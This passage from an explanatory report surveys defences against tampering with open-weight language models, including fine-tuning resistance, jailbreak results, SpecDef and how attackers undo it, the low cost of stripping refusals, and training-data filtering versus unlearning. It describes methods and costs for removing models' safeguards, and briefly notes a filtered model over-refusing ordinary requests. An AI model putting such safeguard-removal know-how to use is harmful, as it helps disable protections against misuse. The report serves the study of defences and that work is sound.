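Resistance to fine-tuning also doesn't seem to make a model resistant to jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tested defences designed to survive fine-tuning, and attacks that needed very little computing power raised success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* notes that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because manipulating its prompts or activations takes far fewer resources. Tamirisa and colleagues had not included jailbreak resistance among TAR's aims.

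Among the five hardened models, TAR gave the clearest protection against tampering, reducing the worst score by 0.12. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended model. Roughly 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, a defence based on contrasting harmful and harmless activations, kept the model's ability but hardly changed the worst score (0.87 against 0.88). It helped more against harmless fine-tuning, where the average score was 0.26 instead of 0.35.

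Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings from each defence's original paper. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. A third, SDD, is meant to make a model deteriorate under harmful fine-tuning, as SEAM is, but on two of the models its average harmfulness score was within 0.04 of the undefended version's. SEAM uses a different method and wasn't tested, but SDD's failure is a reason to wait for outside results before relying on SEAM.

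The defences were more useful against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, it cut Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The improvement was smaller on other models, and it disappeared under the full attack, where every defence they tuned still allowed a score of at least 0.82. The weak attack resembles what a customer might get past a provider that screens fine-tuning data and limits training. Tamper resistance may therefore be more useful for closed models with a fine-tuning service than for the open-weight models it was designed for.

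### The limits of slowing an attacker down

Many defences try to slow down harmful fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues analysed the limits of this approach and found that an attacker who understands it can always restore normal speed with moderate effort.

Fine-tuning resembles walking downhill in fog, with the model's error as the height of the ground. On a gentle slope, long steps are safe. In a narrow ravine, a long step lands higher up the opposite wall, so the walker has to take short ones. The sharpness of the ravine is called curvature. For a well-known method of taking such steps, which is the best possible of its type on simple landscapes, the number needed is at least about

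*d* × √(2*L*/*ε*) − 1.

Here *L* is the curvature, *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the ones the attacker wants, and *ε* is how close the attacker needs to get to the lowest possible error. Multiplying the curvature by 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by about 100. If the curvature is high enough, the safe steps become so small that the computer's rounding erases them, and any longer step ruins the model.

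Rosati and colleagues used this to build a defence called SpecDef. It greatly amplifies some of the signals passing through selected layers of the network, then adds layers that shrink them by the same amount. Multiplying 5 by 10,000 and then dividing by 10,000 still gives 5, so the model's answers stay the same. But a tiny change to a weight in between can now have thousands of times the effect.

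SpecDef has almost no effect on the model's abilities, and applying it to ten layers of the 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss takes under 15 seconds. With strong enough amplification, ordinary fine-tuning ruined the protected models at every setting Rosati and colleagues tried, while all ten older defences in their comparison failed. However, SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to publish a model's weights.

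They then proved that a determined attacker can undo this kind of protection. Under standard assumptions about the network, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weights, and an attacker who can edit the weights can lower it again. Doing so makes the model larger, so it takes more memory and time to train. This overhead grows only with the logarithm of the amplification the defender applies.

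To measure the cost, they protected a small model with 360 million weights and then attacked it.

| Amplification | Approximate size of the model the attacker needed, compared with the protected version |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 times |
| 1 million | 6 times |
| 10 million | 10 times |

Increasing amplification a hundredfold, from 100,000 to 10 million, made the attacker's model only two and a half times as large. At the highest amplification level, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which fits on many consumer graphics cards, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The same proportional increase would cost far more for a model the size of GLM-5.3, though a well-funded group could still afford it.

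The proof covers only defences that work by slowing down fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that every trained-in safeguard must fail. SEAM, for example, relies partly on making an attack take longer, but also on making it destructive to the model, which the theorem doesn't directly address. Rosati and colleagues conclude that stronger guarantees would require a different approach, and suggest tying a model to approved hardware or encrypting it.

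Proposals to make models run only on approved hardware or through encryption are far from ready. Casper and colleagues report that current methods for running encrypted models can handle only tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model has. They also point out that a model restricted in either way isn't really open-weight, because people can't use it independently.

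### Is imperfect protection worth having?

The case for tamper resistance is much stronger for accidental misuse than for deliberate attack, a distinction Rosati and colleagues make. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes won't try 40 combinations of settings to find one that breaks the model's safeguards. It would benefit from a defence that keeps refusals intact during ordinary adaptation, even if an expert could remove that defence in an afternoon. CRL's modest success against harmless fine-tuning suggests this goal is realistic.

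Making tampering harder might also give developers a better defence in court. Tamirisa and colleagues say that developers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and could be liable if people can easily adapt their models to cause it.

Deliberate attackers can currently remove trained-in safeguards very easily. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals cost more, about $4,400, because the model is much larger. Only one attacker has to pay, since others can download the altered copy. Collecting suitable training data may be a greater obstacle than computing power, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this hinders attackers.

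The cost of breaking a safeguard also falls over time. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some rough figures. If only hardware improves, the cost of a given amount of training falls by a factor of about 1.4 each year. If training methods improve as well, the factor may be about 4.2. Suppose a developer wants to keep out anyone with a budget of $10,000 for three years. The safeguard would have to cost

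$10,000 × 1.4<sup>3</sup> ≈ $27,000

to break today at the slower rate, and more than $700,000 at the faster one. The faster figure is uncertain because improvements in training methods come in irregular jumps.

According to the essay, the cost of training a similar model from scratch also limits how much protection any safeguard can provide, since an attacker could do that instead. That cost is falling too. Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, cost an estimated $10 million to train. At the faster rate, training a similar model would cost less than $100,000 in about four years. AI models are also getting better at the engineering that tampering requires, so attackers will need less expertise.

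A temporary barrier could still be useful if people use the time to patch vulnerable software or improve screening for dangerous genetic material, which three years might be enough to do. But the people most likely to carry out a biological attack would also need a laboratory and trained staff, and a group that can pay for those probably won't give up over a $10,000 computing bill. The same bill could deter a larger share of would-be hackers, who may need little beyond the model and a computer.

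Tamper resistance can also make a model less capable. A developer who used TAR would impose that loss on all its users to delay a few attackers, and some users would choose a competitor's model instead. SEAM has only a small effect on ability, which makes it more attractive if its protection survives outside testing. A defence with almost no side effects could be worth adding even if it stopped only careless or poorly equipped attackers.

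It would be much harder to justify publishing a dangerous model by relying on such a defence, because people can keep attacking it for as long as copies of the model exist. OpenAI didn't rely on tamper resistance when it decided to release gpt-oss, since it ran its tests on the assumption that the safeguards would fail.

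## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of training last longer than refusal?

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data protects against tampering for longer than training the model to refuse or trying to make it forget the material afterwards. In the best-known test, filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, while other groups' defences had usually failed within a few hundred. But 10,000 steps cost only about $50 in computing time. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, and filtering probably does little to limit abilities like hacking, which depend on general skill.

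### Refusing and not knowing

Dombrowski and colleagues measure dangerous capability as how much a model knows multiplied by how often it complies. Refusal training lowers compliance, while filtering the training data lowers knowledge. An attacker who removes a filtered model's refusals still has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable texts as well as computing time.

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge after training, through unlearning. This is cheaper than training a new model on filtered data, but the knowledge often comes back quickly.

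### Why unlearned knowledge returns

Unlearning tends to change how a model uses its knowledge without erasing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that calls such changes a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. An attacker only has to remove the wrapper, which takes much less training than teaching the model the subject from scratch.

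Rathi and Radford (2026) compared data filtering with unlearning in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small know too little about weapons for a useful test. Their unlearning method, RMU, pushes a model's activations on the unwanted subject towards random values. The unlearned model started out much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it needed less fine-tuning to catch up with an ordinary model, which suggests that much of its medical knowledge had survived. A model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as the unlearned model, and one trained with a more precise filter needed 13 times as much.

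Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found a larger gap for ordinary filtering. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to keep it from knowing biology. Restoring the model's performance on biology took 13 million tokens of fine-tuning after they used RMU, and 85 million when they instead left the biology articles out of training.

### How the Deep Ignorance models were made

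O'Brien and colleagues, who include researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran the largest of these experiments on language models. They had an AI model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats, then flagged as suspicious any training document with at least two of those terms. About 91% of documents had fewer and went straight into the training data.

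A small AI classifier could then check the suspicious documents and restore the harmless ones to the training data. Running it took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens. For the main part of the training, they removed every suspicious document from the filtered models' data, 8.42% of the total, without a second check. In a shorter final stage, they removed 9.36% of documents for one version and 4.96% for another, which used the classifier. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training.

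The tests used questions from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP set that Tamirisa and colleagues also used. The questions cover knowledge related to biological threats but are meant to be harmless themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second, harder test, the model judged each possible answer separately and couldn't compare them.

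On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

Filtering a subject out of training may harm a model's performance more on closely related subjects than on distant ones. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a study of models with up to 1 billion weights, filtering out medicine raised the largest model's error by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions, and only 0.03 on other subjects. A developer who filters out hazardous biology should therefore expect the model to become somewhat worse at ordinary biology.

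### How the filtered models stood up to tampering

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the same collection of threat-related documents, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training defences. Those defences were circuit breaking (here, scrambling the model's activations on hazardous biology) and circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training.

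Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions unchanged. Wikipedia articles are unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken models much about biological threats, so those models must have kept the knowledge all along.

Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions before any tampering. It also did better on those questions when researchers interfered with the model's activations, though filtering did better on the harder test. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall.

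O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology. They had Claude rewrite the threat-related documents with errors and mixed them into the final stage of training. This may have slowed relearning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess the answers to multiple-choice questions.

The filter's key terms came from the same documents that the researchers later used for the attack, so it fitted the test closely. A real developer might have to guess which documents an attacker will use, and so may leave more of the relevant knowledge in the training data.

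### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model hasn't learned certain facts, but it can still use them if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An attacker could supply such text directly or connect the model to a search tool.

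Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject even when the answer is provided. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract. The fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract made up for the missing knowledge.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the right document could read it without a model. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so they don't test whether a filtered model could guide someone through difficult laboratory work. A more capable model might do that by combining and explaining several papers that the user couldn't follow.

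The provider of a closed service could make use of the same weakness by training one filtered model and giving it access to a database of sensitive biology only when a vetted scientist is using it.

### How cheaply the knowledge can be taught back

The 10,000 steps offer limited protection because that much fine-tuning is short and inexpensive. It uses 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the model's original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50, assuming that the 17 hours O'Brien and colleagues reported on two chips covered all four of their runs. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be about $170, which almost anyone could still afford.

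Obtaining the right texts may cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection, and the WMDP documents and questions together had cost over $200,000 to make. They think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something similar. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to collect, but nobody has measured how good the collection would have to be. As with removing refusals, one person could do the work and share the retrained model.

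Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences and help biologists predict what a mutation will do. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and some were trained without any proteins from viruses. This filtering made them worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with size, mostly because larger unfiltered models had learned more about viruses.

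Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, then restored nearly all of the lost ability. Matching the unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences cost between $47 and $79 for the model with 3 billion weights. At the same prices, it cost about $15 for the model with 650 million weights and about $1 for the one with 150 million. The cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models if it keeps rising with size, but a trend across a few small models is weak evidence that it will. The tests also measured general predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

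### More precise filters and suppression during training

Removing whole documents is an imprecise way to remove knowledge. A mostly harmless article can contain one hazardous paragraph, and a model can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some French from occasional phrases in its English training data.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. A classifier marked the medical words and phrases in each document, and the software replaced them with a blank symbol. On medical text, their largest model then did only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents weakened the model much less, to the level of one trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power.

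Glarou and Jaggi went further and made the model worse at medicine throughout its training. They first removed the documents with the most medical content. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. This resembles unlearning, but it happens while the model is still forming its knowledge.

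The table shows how much fine-tuning it took to bring back the unwanted subject in three of the studies.

| Study and size of model | Safeguard | Tokens needed to restore the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million weights | Unlearning | 13 million |
| | Filtering | 85 million to 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion weights | Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| | Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
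| | Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| | Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | Filtering documents | Withstood up to 305 million |

Relearning took about 20 times as much training with suppression as with filtering alone, and suppression caused almost no loss on general text. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million weights. But 2.09 million tokens is very little training. At roughly six calculations per weight for each token, a single data-centre chip could get through them in about a minute. After a longer attack, the suppressed model also ended up level with the token-filtered one on medical questions.

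The studies' results differ widely partly because they defined success differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped fine-tuning when their model predicted medical journal articles as well as an unfiltered model trained on educational web pages. Fine-tuning on journal articles teaches their style as well as their content, so the model could probably reach that standard without relearning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

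### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering also depends on recognising the dangerous material. According to figures cited by Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues' filter caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were flagged correctly. A stricter filter would remove more useful data, and a looser one would let more dangerous data through.

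Some researchers avoid this problem by keeping the dangerous material but confining what the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues reserved part of their network for biology, changed only the weights in that part when the model trained on articles labelled as biology, and set those weights to zero at the end of training. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology then took 92 million tokens, as many as after their strictest filter, which had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method slowed learning of other subjects by about 6%.

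*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A developer could publish a model without the modules and keep the full version for vetted users. Filtering the training data instead would require training a new model for each combination of subjects. In models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject.

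The modules worked better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the whole model learns from them. With modules, much of that learning seems to go into the virology module, because it already specialises in the subject. After the modules were gone, the model knew as much about the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the filtered model.

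Roland and colleagues tested relearning with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the lost ability. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation between modules.

### Filtering in released models

Some developers already filter the training data of models they publish. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples, along with two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out many viral sequences. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes has since improved some of its abilities with viruses.

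It is hard to tell how much filtering contributes to the safety of general-purpose models. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering didn't say exactly what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering OpenAI tested on gpt-oss was ineffective. This result may differ from that of *Deep Ignorance* because of the quality of the filter or because of the model. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. The largest language model in the experiments above had 6.9 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as GLM-5.3.

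### Knowledge and skill

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, and poorly on tendencies such as being abusive or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A model needs no specialist facts to behave in these ways, so it can learn to do so from almost any text.

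Hacking is difficult to filter out for a different reason. Finding and exploiting a flaw takes some specialist knowledge, but it also takes ordinary programming skills such as reading code, testing ideas and fixing mistakes. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities this closely tied to useful ones.

GLM-5.3 suggests that keeping hacking ability out of a model this way would be hard. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* says the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. Its ExploitBench score still rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The company says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it expanded this training. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* quotes the company describing the model as "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities".

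The two versions share a base model, so any filter on its pre-training data applied to both and didn't prevent the increase. Z.ai doesn't say whether the later training included security tasks, so some of the ability may have been less accidental than "emergent" implies. But if programming practice produced even part of the increase, a developer would have to give up some of the model's coding skill to prevent that part.

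Roland and colleagues separated cybersecurity from other subjects, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers about it. A model could predict such papers poorly and still be good at finding flaws in code.

### Does ignorance count as resistance to jailbreaks?

Unlike refusal, leaving dangerous knowledge out of training can make a successful jailbreak useless. The jailbreak gets the model to try to help, but if the model never learned the answer, it gives a vague or mistaken one.

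Prompts did little to draw missing knowledge out of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Filtering the training data held up better on average than circuit breaking against an automated search for prompts. Circuit breaking did better when the prompt contained 16 similar questions with their answers, and the two defences together also withstood that attack.

Standard jailbreak tests could miss the protection that comes from filtering training data, because measures such as StrongREJECT don't check whether an answer is correct. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but false medical answers, such as listing heart disease as a possible cause of dry lips. If a model answered a question about weapons this way, a judge might count the answer as a success for the attacker.

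The same example shows that a model trained without dangerous knowledge still needs to refuse, because an ordinary user who asks about a filtered subject is better off with a refusal than with an invented answer. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) takes roughly the view that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise requests about it, so its method keeps hazardous passages in the training data and puts a special marker in front of them. That may help with refusals, but the knowledge stays in the weights, where someone who removes the refusals can use it.

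Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. It seems to have learned to recognise words it had hardly seen before. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.
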